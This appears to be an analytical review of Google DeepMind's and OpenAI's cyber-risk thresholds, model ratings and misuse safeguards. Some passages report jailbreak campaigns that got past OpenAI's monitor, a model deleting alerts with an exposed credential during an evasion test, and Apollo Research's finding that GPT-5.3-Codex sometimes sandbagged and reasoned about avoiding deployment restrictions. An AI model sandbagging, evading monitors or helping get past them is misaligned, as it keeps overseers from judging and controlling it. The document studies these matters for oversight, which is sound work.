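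The new wording is closer to what people care about, since a cheaper attack does no harm unless someone carries it out. It can also cover help to novices, speedup of experts and larger numbers of attacks, because any of these could raise expected harm. But it is much harder to check. Under the old wording, outsiders with cost estimates could have argued about whether a model made attacks ten times cheaper. Google gives no figure for "sufficient" or "severe", so outsiders can't tell how much extra harm would meet the new threshold.

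Removing the autonomy level also left a gap in coverage of opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations, which are probably the first attacks that models will automate. AISI concluded in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside them. A Gemini model with that ability would have come close to the old autonomy level, but under the new wording it would reach the CCL only if the combined harm from its attacks was severe.

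Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) kept this wording but recommended stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The added measures are meant to protect against insiders and well-funded non-state groups. Google accepts that states might want a model this capable, but argues that even tighter security would hold back innovation too much, given that defenders could automate their own work and society could adapt. This approach relies on defenders because anyone who steals the weights can remove the model's safeguards.

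### Why the alert comes before the threshold

Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, and again if a later version has improved enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. Between assessments, a model can become more capable through further training or better tools. A company that waited for a test to show that a model had reached the CCL might already have released such a model by then.

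Google therefore sets an alert threshold "marginally earlier" than the CCL. A model that passes it might reach the CCL before the next assessment. The right distance between the two depends on how fast models improve, how long the company waits between tests, and how long it needs to prepare safeguards. If the length of task a model can complete doubles every *d* months, the company tests every *T* months, and safeguards take *L* months to prepare, then:

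Alert level = CCL level ÷ 2^((T + L) / d)

In an invented example, the CCL corresponds to tasks that take a person 40 hours, and the safeguards are ready to switch on. The table uses AISI's two estimates of the doubling time for cyber tasks.

| Doubling time | Time between tests | Time to prepare safeguards | Alert level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 6 months | None | 24 hours |
| 4.7 months | 6 months | None | 17 hours |
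| 4.7 months | 3 months | None | 26 hours |
| 4.7 months | 6 months | 3 months | 11 hours |

Faster progress in model capabilities requires a lower alert level, but testing twice as often offsets the effect of faster progress. Slow work on safeguards also lowers the alert level, by more than a third if preparation takes three months.

Google's framework does not use such a formula. In version 1.0, Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 set no fixed interval. Instead, Google may test more often or adjust the alert if progress suggests that its "safety buffer" is too small. This flexibility makes sense when progress is hard to predict, but it means outsiders cannot check the size of the buffer.

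The alert gives Google time before a model reaches a CCL. Google also allows for error in its tests and threat models when it decides whether a model has reached one. If it can't rule out that the model has, it rates the model "cannot rule out" and applies safeguards accordingly. OpenAI's canary thresholds address the same uncertainty, and the EU's Code of Practice also requires a safety margin.

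Once a model crosses the alert threshold, Google must assess how close the model is to the CCL, analyse the risk and draw up a response plan. Most plans centre on safeguards such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use and closing abusive accounts. Google doesn't have to write a safety case until a model reaches the CCL. Below that level, it makes a one-sentence inability argument that the risk is acceptable because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm.

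Google DeepMind's commitments have loosened over time. In version 1.0, it committed to pausing deployment or development, or adding measures such as more precise tests, if a model passed its evaluation thresholds before safeguards were ready. Under version 2.0, a response plan could include a pause but didn't have to. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 contain no commitment to pause development, though Google still bars general release of a model at the CCL until an internal body has approved its safety case.

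Version 3.1 also changed how Google can respond when a model passes the alert but is still far from the CCL. Google can now move the alert, whereas in version 3.0 it could add further assessments.

### The Gemini ratings

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the cyber alert threshold. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which reasons for longer before answering, also reached it. The Gemini 2.5 models solved six of the 12 hard challenges from the bottleneck study. Google concluded that neither model had reached the CCL, but thought a revision of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach it within a few months, and sped up its work on safeguards. Google last updated the model cards for Pro and Deep Think, the short documents that describe each model and its test results, on 27 June and 1 August 2025.

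Gemini 3 Pro followed in November 2025 and solved 11 of the 12, which put it above the alert threshold. Google still rated it below the CCL, citing its failure to finish any of the 13 complete attacks in the newer set. Outside testers found that it was faster than people at some tasks, such as basic reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but still struggled with hard ones. Google kept its safeguards as a precaution.

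Gemini 3.1 Pro received the same rating in February 2026. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* quotes Google's finding that the model had passed the alert threshold but "still does not reach the levels of uplift required for the ...". This reason is about how much the model helps an attacker, whereas the deciding evidence for Gemini 3 Pro was what it could not finish alone.

Google changed how it released its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported on 1 October that Argon would go first to selected cyber defenders through the Fairwind Program. Google said the model had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against the cyber CCL. It also covers outside testing and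 how well the safeguards catch cyber misuse and resist jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions.

The staged release doesn't show whether Argon has reached the CCL, because Google applies safeguards both before and after a model reaches that level. Version 3.1 also allows a low-risk release to a few trusted testers without a full assessment. An internal body must first judge, based on a safety case, that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached the CCL.

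Four weeks after the first reports about Argon, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Carbon in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, describing it as Google's strongest model, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" capabilities. On 23 November, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page listed a card for Argon but none for Carbon, so readers could not find a cyber rating there under Carbon's name. Google may have tested Carbon without publishing a separate card, or may regard it as a version of Argon.

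### Tracked capability levels

In April 2026 Google added tracked capability levels (TCLs) for abilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm. Flynn and colleagues said the purpose was to spot less extreme risks sooner. Unlike an alert threshold, which concerns when a model might become able to cause severe harm, a TCL concerns a smaller harm that the model could help cause now.

| | Alert threshold | TCL | CCL |
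|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in question | Severe | Significant | Severe |
| Meaning | The model may reach the CCL before the next assessment | The model may already add to the risk | The model may already add to the risk |
| Google's main duty | Assess how close the CCL is and draw up a response plan | Show before general release that the remaining risk is acceptable | The same, with a safety case |

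For example, a model reaches the TCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of significant harm. It might then stay at that level for years without getting close to the CCL or, if it is improving quickly, pass the alert for the CCL soon afterward.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes TCLs because Google had previously tied most of its required safeguards to severe harm. But Google set no TCL for cyber risk, so the praise doesn't apply there. Six months later, Google assessed Argon against both a TCL and a CCL for CBRN weapons, but only against a CCL for cyber.

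Cyber would have been a natural place to start setting TCLs. Attacks such as those on Change Healthcare and Jaguar Land Rover did significant harm by any ordinary standard, and Google could have set a TCL at the point where a model would help more gangs carry out similar attacks. Without that TCL, a model that gave this help but stayed below the CCL would require a response plan only if it crossed the alert threshold, and Google would decide what the plan contained.

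### Whether the alert still warns

Almost eight months passed between the Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro model cards, and every Pro model in that period was above the alert threshold and below the CCL. In Google's favour, this is roughly how an early alert should work. The company learned that its models were becoming useful to attackers and began strengthening its safeguards before it judged stronger ones necessary. An alert only weeks before the CCL would have left much less time for this.

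A model earlier than Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold. The alert shows only whether a model has reached that threshold, so it couldn't show how close Gemini 3 Pro was to the Critical Capability Level (CCL). Any further warning had to come from other tests.

The eight-month wait is also hard to reconcile with a "marginally earlier" alert. At the doubling times AISI estimated, the cyber tasks that leading models could complete would have become two to three times longer in that time. Gemini may have improved more slowly than that, or the margin may have been wide from the start.

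A third possibility is that the CCL itself changed. Google rewrote it in September 2025, after rating the Gemini 2.5 models and before rating Gemini 3 Pro. Google's CBRN ratings show that a rewrite can affect whether a model crosses the alert threshold. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think crossed the CBRN alert threshold, and for a time Google could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL. Under the new framework, Gemini 3 Pro did not cross the alert threshold, although it did better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about as well on a virology test. Google said the new framework was better calibrated to real-world harm. That may be right, but it means that a newer model can fall below the alert threshold without being less capable.

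The cyber alert remained in effect after the same change, which is some evidence that Google didn't rewrite the framework to remove the alert. The published ratings don't show whether the cyber CCL became harder to reach.

Google's two sets of challenges make it difficult to measure how far Gemini is from the alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro scored close to the maximum on the hard individual tasks and zero on the complete attacks. If one model failed every complete attack at the second stage and its successor failed at the second-to-last, both would score zero out of 13, and the improvement would not show until the score suddenly jumped. Google could give more warning by publishing how many stages each model completed.

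The complete attacks are also an awkward way to test for the current CCL. They measure whether a model can work alone, which was the subject of the autonomy level that Google had just dropped. A tenfold cut in costs requires a model to do almost everything, so the model's failure on all 13 attacks was better evidence against a cut that large than against the smaller savings that might be enough to add severe harm.

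Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that Slater, whose company's AI agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, considered such benchmarks "useless" by late 2025. He wanted tests of longer attacks in realistic environments that also record the effort and cost. Google has met part of this criticism, because its challenges are private and the newer set simulates longer attacks. But it has published only the number of attacks Gemini 3 Pro finished, although its own threat modelling focuses on cost.

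Google's power to move the alert threshold is the most questionable part of version 3.1. The power has a good purpose, because an alert based on tests that are too easy will go off for every model, and staff will learn to ignore it. Google may move the threshold only if the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL. But Google makes both judgements itself, after seeing the result, and has a commercial interest in releasing the model. If it raised the threshold each time a model reached it, the threshold would only track Gemini's progress and give no warning of the CCL. Publishing the old and new thresholds, with each model's score against both, would let outsiders judge whether Google had fixed an alert that was too sensitive or weakened a useful one.

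## OpenAI's below-threshold finding and warning in late 2025

Like Google, OpenAI once had a cyber level below the one that triggered its main restrictions, which it called High. It called the lower level Medium and defined it by how much time a model saved skilled attackers. In April 2025 it dropped Medium and rewrote the definition of High. That November it relied on the new definition to argue that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model most capable at hacking that it had released, was still below High. Three weeks later it warned that its next models might reach High.

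### From time saved to bottlenecks removed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four cyber levels. A model at Low, the lowest level, could help an attacker with tasks such as translation but couldn't carry out any meaningful part of an attack. The table compares the two middle levels with the definition that replaced them.

| Level | What the model can do | OpenAI's reason for concern |
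|---|---|---|
| Medium, December 2023 | Makes skilled operators much faster at key tasks, for example more than twice as fast | Skill at carrying out attacks is scarce and usually comes from experience |
| High, December 2023 | Develops high-value exploits against hardened targets with no human help, or carries out such an operation from a detailed plan | These exploits are scarce, and attackers of many skill levels could use them |
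| High, April 2025 | Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, including by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the finding and exploiting of vulnerabilities that matter in practice | A larger volume of automated attacks could upset the balance between attackers and defenders |

Under the 2023 definition, a model moved from Medium to High when it could work without the expert it had been speeding up. The 2025 definition is about the number of attacks, and it is easier to meet in some ways because targets only have to be "reasonably" hardened and vulnerabilities only have to matter in practice. OpenAI deliberately left weaker flaws out of the 2023 definition because attackers could already buy them cheaply.

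The consequences of a High rating also changed. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk, but would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable precautions. This change is smaller than it sounds. The old limit applied to a model's score after OpenAI had added safeguards, so a very capable model could pass if it refused enough of the test questions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical online essay, calls the old method inadequate because users can bypass refusals that work well in a simple test. Since 2025, OpenAI has rated what a model can do without refusals and assessed the safeguards separately.

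OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival.

OpenAI said it dropped Low and Medium because they had played no practical part in its work, which is fair, since a Medium rating never stopped a release. But Medium was the only level defined by how much a model speeds up experts, so after April 2025 OpenAI had no cyber level based directly on that speedup.

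The 2025 wording may soon change. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than its current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that most of it dated from 2023.

### The objection to "automating"

The essay mainly criticizes the new High threshold for being vague and for requiring "automating", since AI might massively boost human attackers before it automates their work. For example, a model might cut the time a skilled attacker needs for an intrusion from 40 hours to 4, even if the attacker still has to correct it at several stages. The attacker could then carry out ten times as many intrusions, though the model wouldn't have automated any of them from start to finish.

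This model would have far exceeded the 2023 example figure for Medium. It might also count as High under the 2025 definition, because "including by automating" could mean that automation is only one way to remove a bottleneck. But when OpenAI assessed its models in late 2025, it considered only the two automated routes, so the critic's narrower reading applied in practice.

The essay also objects to how OpenAI treats test results. OpenAI calls them a lower bound on what a model can do, but a developer arguing that a model is safe needs an upper bound. The essay recommends adding a safety buffer to allow for better elicitation after the test, similar to the margin Buhl and colleagues suggest for safety cases. OpenAI says in its framework that it takes the uncertainty into account, but it doesn't specify a buffer.

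Failing to detect High cyber capability would matter for OpenAI's internal use of a model as well as for misuse by customers. High capability also requires safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues harmful aims of its own, before OpenAI uses the model widely internally. OpenAI's reason is that a model good at hacking might break out of its test environment or evade monitoring. The essay notes that no other category clearly triggers these safeguards. Its author was less worried about misuse by customers, since a company can withdraw a model it hosts once misuse becomes clear.

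### Three skills and three benchmarks

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the document on testing and safeguards that accompanied the model, sets out the argument that it was below High:

1. A model reaches High by one of the two automated routes in the April 2025 definition.
2. Every past incident that caused severe harm by either route demanded three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to scale the damage or avoid discovery.
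3. OpenAI has a benchmark associated with each skill, and a High model would have to excel on all three.
4. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max wasn't consistent enough, so it is below High.

The claim about past incidents is hard to check because OpenAI doesn't name them. It also seems inconsistent with OpenAI's definition of severe harm, since no known cyberattack has come close to that level. OpenAI must have used a lower standard of harm for this claim.

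Even with a lower bar, some of the best-known attacks don't fit OpenAI's analysis. The gang that attacked Change Healthcare needed only a stolen password to get in, and the group behind WannaCry used an exploit that the NSA had developed. Either OpenAI left these cases out or they are counterexamples. A model could therefore help with an attack that causes billions of dollars in losses while lacking a skill that OpenAI treats as essential.

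The next table shows how OpenAI tested the skills. The CTF score comes from OpenAI's December warning, and the CVE-Bench score comes from *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, an online review of the model.

| Benchmark | Task | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional CTFs | Solve difficult public challenges that take at least two exploitation steps | One success in 12 attempts | 76% |
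| CVE-Bench | Find and exploit real flaws in web applications without seeing the source code | Success on a single attempt | 80% |
| Cyber range | Complete a multi-step attack in an emulated network | One success in 16 attempts | 6 of 8 scenarios, and part of another |

These were large improvements. GPT-5, released in August, had failed all four range scenarios for which OpenAI reported its results. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max completely failed only the most sophisticated one, in which it had to work through an unreliable connection to an intermediate machine. OpenAI nevertheless judged both the CTF and CVE-Bench results to be below its threshold for "potentially High" capability. In its discussion of the results, OpenAI didn't say what score would meet the threshold on either test.

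OpenAI acknowledged that its benchmarks have limits. CTFs test isolated skills along pre-planned paths, so they don't show whether a model can run a whole campaign, deceive people or adapt to an opponent. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, whose flaws have a narrower impact than flaws in operating systems. The cyber range has no active defenders or monitoring that might disrupt an attack. It also has fewer irrelevant files and other distractions than a network people have used for years, so the best attack route is easier to find.

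These limitations mostly make the tests easier than real attacks, which helps an inability argument. If a model can't exploit a simple web application reliably, it probably can't attack a hardened network reliably either. AISI's template uses the same inference from easy tasks to hard ones.

OpenAI described excelling on all three benchmarks as "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so good results can't establish that a model is High. The review *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* objects that a model that excels at every test should count as at least High, and that a developer who disagrees needs a harder test. The objection is a good one, because otherwise OpenAI could use a poor score to show that a model was below High, but dismiss a perfect score because the tests were too easy.

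### Whether attackers need consistency

OpenAI said consistency matters because failed attempts cost money and give defenders more chances to notice an attack. It concluded that even occasional mistakes, if they form a pattern, are incompatible with the large-scale operations that define the High threshold.

That seems too strict. SaferAI estimates that ransomware gangs without AI already fail in more than nine out of ten attempts against small firms. An attacker with thousands of possible targets can fail against most of them and still succeed overall.

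Consistency matters more for some attacks than others. An intruder inside a closely watched company may get only one chance. Someone looking for a flaw in widely used software can often install a copy and attack it privately, where nobody will notice the failures. This second activity is close to the vulnerability route in OpenAI's definition, and there a model that succeeds one time in five could still be very useful. If the attempts were independent, its chance of at least one success in 12 would be:

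1 − (1 − 0.2)¹² ≈ 0.93

A CVE-Bench average is also a poor measure of consistency. OpenAI used 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges. A model that solved 27 of them every time and the other seven never would score 79%, while a model that solved each of the 34 four times out of five would score 80%. The first model is perfectly consistent on the challenges it can solve, and an attacker who knew which flaws it could exploit would probably prefer it. OpenAI could show which pattern its model is closer to by publishing how often it solved each challenge.

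### Why two testers disagreed

GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's own capture-the-flag (CTF) tests, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76%. But Irregular, which also tested both models for OpenAI, found the newer model similar to GPT-5 or slightly weaker.

| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5 solved | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (18) | 17 | 17 |
| Medium (17) | 11 | 9 |
| Hard (6) | 1 | 0 |

OpenAI's main explanation concerns the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Hacking tasks fill it quickly, because a model may have to explore many paths and run commands that print long logs. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first model OpenAI trained to continue across several windows. It condenses its earlier work and carries on in a new window, a process called compaction.

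OpenAI let the model use up to ten context windows in its own tests. Irregular had the software needed for compaction but not enough time to experiment with it extensively. Irregular's results may therefore show what the model could do without its most important improvement.

Compaction probably doesn't explain the whole difference. According to *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, the intermediate model GPT-5-Codex had already scored 50% on the CTFs, so almost half of the rise from 27% to 76% came before OpenAI had a model trained to use compaction. If that earlier improvement reflected a general gain in hacking skill, Irregular should have seen some of it in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max even with a single context window.

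The choice of challenges may also have mattered. OpenAI's CTFs are public, so its models may have seen some solutions in training. Google DeepMind's bottleneck study used a private library of challenges from Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs. If Irregular used similarly private challenges for OpenAI, prior exposure would have helped the models less. OpenAI and Irregular also scored differently, since OpenAI counted a CTF as solved if a model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts.

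Irregular concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, and that the results didn't suggest it could automate attacks by either route in OpenAI's definition. This was the only outside evidence in OpenAI's cyber assessment. It was also the evidence most likely to understate the model's ability, because an attacker would have had more time than Irregular to learn how to use compaction.

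OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the senior staff who review such evidence, concluded that the model had not met the criteria for High. Its recommendations addressed much of this criticism. The group asked for harder tests, faster investment in cyber safeguards, and continued efforts to ensure that outside testers could bring out a model's full ability. It also suggested exploring ways to evaluate cyber harm beyond the framework's two routes, which could include harm from human attackers who become much faster without automating their work.

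### The warning of 10 December

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) announced that the company was planning and evaluating "as though each new model could reach" High. It cited a rise in its models' CTF score from 27% to 76% in about three months. It didn't mention Irregular's less dramatic results, although a company preparing for a threshold has good reason to plan around the higher estimate.

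The warning also described High differently from the framework. The model would have to do one of two things:

| | Framework, April 2025 | Warning, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Automate the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant ones | Develop working zero-day exploits that attack well-defended systems remotely |
| Operations | Automate them from end to end against reasonably hardened targets | "Meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial systems |

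The warning describes vulnerabilities more strictly than the framework does. A model that automatically exploited known flaws in poorly maintained systems might qualify under the framework, but it wouldn't meet the warning's description of developing zero-days against well-defended systems. The warning's wording is closer to the 2023 definition of High.

The warning sets a much looser requirement for operations, because a model can meaningfully assist an intruder without automating anything from start to finish. The model in the earlier example, which reduced 40 hours of work to 4, would probably qualify if it could do the same for a complex and stealthy intrusion. This part of the warning comes close to answering the essay's criticism.

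It is less clear whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have qualified as High. Irregular's finding of "limited assistance" suggests not, but that finding depended on tests that made little use of compaction. OpenAI presented the new wording as an explanation of High rather than an amendment, and it didn't reassess the model. A threshold that can mean either "automate" or "meaningfully assist" gives the company a lot of room to decide when a model has reached it.

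In Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, OpenAI's Fouad Matin said the main reason for the warning was models' ability to work for long periods. This ability makes brute-force attacks, in which an attacker tries a huge number of possibilities, more practical. Matin added that any defended environment would catch such attacks "pretty easily".

If Matin was right, the model stayed below High in large part because of defenders' monitoring. Yet none of OpenAI's three benchmarks included active defenders. CVE-Bench measured the risk of detection only indirectly, by assuming that a model that fails less often is less likely to be noticed. Irregular did test evasion, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max succeeded 43% of the time.

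OpenAI gave no date for its first model rated High for cyber risk. It had issued a similar warning about biological weapons in June 2025, and in July it released ChatGPT Agent, which it rated High for that risk. The December announcement therefore included planned safeguards, including training models to refuse clear abuse, monitoring that could block answers or pass requests to a weaker model, and special access for people who defend computer systems.

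### GPT-5.2-Codex

Eight days after the warning, OpenAI released another coding model that it rated below High. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) repeats the three-skill argument but returns to the framework's original word, "automating", instead of "meaningfully assist". The Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership again decided that the model wasn't consistent enough.

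OpenAI called GPT-5.2-Codex its most cyber-capable model yet. It had the company's best CTF score so far and did slightly better than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on CVE-Bench. But it passed eight of the 11 cyber range scenarios, one fewer than the older model, and failed two that the older model had passed.

Chance could account for some of this. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. If its true success rate is one in 16, it will fail all 16 attempts about 36% of the time:

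(15/16)¹⁶ ≈ 0.36

The scoring also seems to have changed. In November, OpenAI gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partial credit for a scenario that it had completed through an unintended misconfiguration. In December, OpenAI listed that model as failing the scenario and the newer model as passing it, although the newer model had also used an unintended route. OpenAI may have fixed the misconfiguration and rerun the test, which would have made the November result out of date, but it doesn't explain the difference.

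Irregular's results changed much more than OpenAI's. This time Irregular used automatic compaction, the model's highest reasoning effort setting, and up to 1,000 turns per challenge.

| Irregular's average success rate | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, all difficulties | GPT-5.2-Codex, medium and hard only |
|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 37% | 79% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 41% | 80% |
| Evading detection | 43% | 49% |

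Success on two kinds of challenge roughly doubled, even though Irregular had left out the easy challenges. The model, the settings and the selection of challenges all changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much compaction contributed. But the increase makes it more likely that the November test understated what OpenAI's models could do.

Irregular also reported that each success cost an average of $5.90 for vulnerability challenges, $17.90 for evasion and $32.80 for network attacks, including the cost of failed runs. At those prices, the cost of failure is a weak reason to rate a model below High. An attacker could afford many failed attempts, and the main obstacle would be detection.

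Other results from Irregular supported the rating better. The model still evaded detection only 49% of the time, which fits Matin's view that defenders would catch many attacks. It also solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan a long operation, respect realistic constraints and recover when something goes wrong. These failures bear directly on whether the model could automate an operation against a defended target, but less on the vulnerability route, where it succeeded in 80% of Irregular's attempts.

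On 5 February 2026, seven weeks after releasing GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) for the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

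## GPT-5.3-Codex and the move from inability to safeguards

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the High threshold. It applied the High safeguards anyway because the model had passed all of OpenAI's canary thresholds, the benchmark scores past which the company can't rule out High. OpenAI could therefore no longer argue that the model was incapable of severe harm, and had to argue instead that its safeguards would keep people from using the model to cause it.

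### What the tests showed

OpenAI used the same three benchmarks as in late 2025, and Irregular again ran its own tests.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional CTFs | Level with its successor | No material change |
| CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber range, 15 scenarios | 53% | 80% |
| Irregular: network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 75% | 72% |
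| Irregular: evading detection | 52% | 53% |
| Irregular: CyScenarioBench | None solved | None solved |

GPT-5.3-Codex improved most clearly on the cyber range, where it passed 12 scenarios and its predecessor passed eight. In one new scenario, the model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, identify its flaw and exploit that flaw. Earlier models had managed this only when testers supplied key technical details. GPT-5.3-Codex also passed the scenario with an unreliable connection, which GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had failed.

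The CVE-Bench result is harder to interpret. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't consistent enough, and CVE-Bench is meant to test consistency. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, for 102 attempts. If it tested both models this way, the rise from 87% to 90% is about three more successes, which could easily be chance.

OpenAI gave no numerical cut-offs in its discussion of the results, so outsiders can't tell whether CVE-Bench or the cyber range had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High. If it was CVE-Bench, the new rating depended on a handful of attempts. The scores show only that the cut-offs were no higher than 90% on CVE-Bench and 80% on the cyber range.

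GPT-5.3-Codex still failed the hardest evasion scenario, which required it to avoid setting off too many alarms. It initially passed by finding a credential that the test's designers had exposed by mistake and using it to delete the alerts, but it failed after OpenAI fixed the mistake. Real companies make similar mistakes, so this failure is weaker evidence of inability than it looks.

Irregular's results also gave little sign that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached a new level of skill. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not treated as High, scored 100% on network attacks, 80% on vulnerabilities and 53% on evasion, matching or beating GPT-5.3-Codex on all three. But Irregular ran the two models with different scaffolds, so their scores are only roughly comparable.

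The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, found more cause for concern. Its experts used GPT-5.3-Codex to find previously unknown bugs in real software, and the model was still producing new results after 50 million tokens and tens of hours of analysis. These results show how useful the model was to experts, which CTF scores can't measure, but they don't show that it could do the work without them.

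### Who has to prove what

OpenAI's inability argument in late 2025 depended on each model falling short on at least one of the three benchmarks, and GPT-5.3-Codex didn't fall short on any. That didn't prove the model had High cyber capability, because OpenAI considers excellent scores necessary but not sufficient for that level.

Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and then either finds that a model has crossed the threshold, finds that it hasn't, or asks for more research. When the evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex left the question open, OpenAI instead applied the High safeguards without deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold.

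This "cannot rule out" rule shifts the burden of proof to the company. Without it, a company could release a model without safeguards even if the model had excelled on every test, by arguing that the tests were too easy to prove anything. Under the rule, a company that wants to drop the safeguards has to build a harder test and show that the model fails it.

However, the burden of proof shifts only once a model passes all three canary thresholds. Excellence at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities is enough for High, but a model with that skill would still be presumed below High if it narrowly missed the cyber range threshold. OpenAI also sets the thresholds, so it decides when the burden shifts.

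Findings from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, are another reason to rely less on inability arguments. Apollo found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, on questions in subjects such as biology, even when nobody had given it a goal that would reward this. In some cases the model reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. These weren't hacking tests, but a low score on any test is poor evidence of inability if the model may have failed deliberately.

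### The safeguard argument

OpenAI's framework suggests three claims a developer can make about misuse. The first is that malicious users can't get harmful help because the model refuses and resists attempts to trick it. The second is that monitoring stops malicious users before they do too much damage, and the third is that the people with access won't misuse the model. OpenAI used all three for GPT-5.3-Codex.

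OpenAI began with a threat model that profiled likely attackers, traced how they might cause severe harm, and identified the "gating steps" where its AI model could make a difference. These steps are much like the bottlenecks in Google DeepMind's study. OpenAI concentrated on long, coordinated campaigns with custom tools, which it distinguished from phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware.

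That focus doesn't fit the High threshold very well, because OpenAI's stated reason for High is that automation could increase the volume of existing attacks. Ordinary criminals could cause much of that increase. The safeguards do cover them to some extent, since OpenAI sorts requests by what the user asks for as well as by how sophisticated the attack is:

| Class of request | Examples | OpenAI's policy |
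|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dual use | Educational or routine security work that someone could misuse | The model helps fully |
| High-risk dual use | Complex exploitation, automated vulnerability research, scanning on a large scale | The model withholds the riskiest information, and frequent users must verify their identity |
| Harmful actions | Malware, theft of credentials or data, destructive attacks on other people's systems | The model refuses |

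The policy for the middle category is not entirely clear. OpenAI trained the model to withhold high-risk information, but also gave logged-in users access to High capabilities by default until they used them often.

OpenAI tested the refusal training on requests it had kept out of the training data. Some came from real users, and OpenAI wrote others to cover rare cases. GPT-5.3-Codex followed the policy more often than GPT-5.2-Codex but slightly less often than GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI said the new model was more helpful with legitimate requests in exchange.

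The second safeguard is a pair of monitoring programs. A fast one picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower one uses reasoning to classify each message. OpenAI set the fast program to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the slower one caught 78% of the risky prompts and 89% of the risky answers, but only 24% of the answers it flagged were risky. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to miss fewer risky messages, but acknowledged that they could delay the discovery of real attackers.

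Hired attackers spent 3,526 hours trying to get past the second monitor. In one campaign, they looked for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that work on many requests. They found six that worked on all six test prompts, or one for every 229 hours. In the other campaign, they found 132 confirmed cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have.

Testers at the UK AI Security Institute were much faster, taking about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak that fitted in a single message. With up to 200 tries per request, the jailbreak got prohibited answers to 78% of a set of requests supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI itself had noticed that more skilled teams succeeded sooner, so the average time across all the hired attackers is a poor guide to how long a capable one would need.

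OpenAI answered that a successful jailbreak isn't enough, because someone who sends hundreds of suspicious messages should attract attention. The company adds up the risk from each account over time, and can warn the user, restrict access or ban them. This is a reasonable answer to an attack that needs 200 tries, but OpenAI published no test of how quickly it catches such users. It also acknowledged that banned users might return under new identities.

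The last safeguard is Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives verified users fewer restrictions on work such as testing a client's defences or analysing malware. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) also described an invitation-only programme for security teams that needed more capable or permissive models. OpenAI published no figures on how well the identity checks work, and didn't expect them to keep out every malicious user.

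Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, reported that OpenAI delayed full access through its API, the interface that lets customers run a model from their own software. This temporary restriction addressed scale more directly, because attackers without full API access would have found it harder to automate large numbers of operations.

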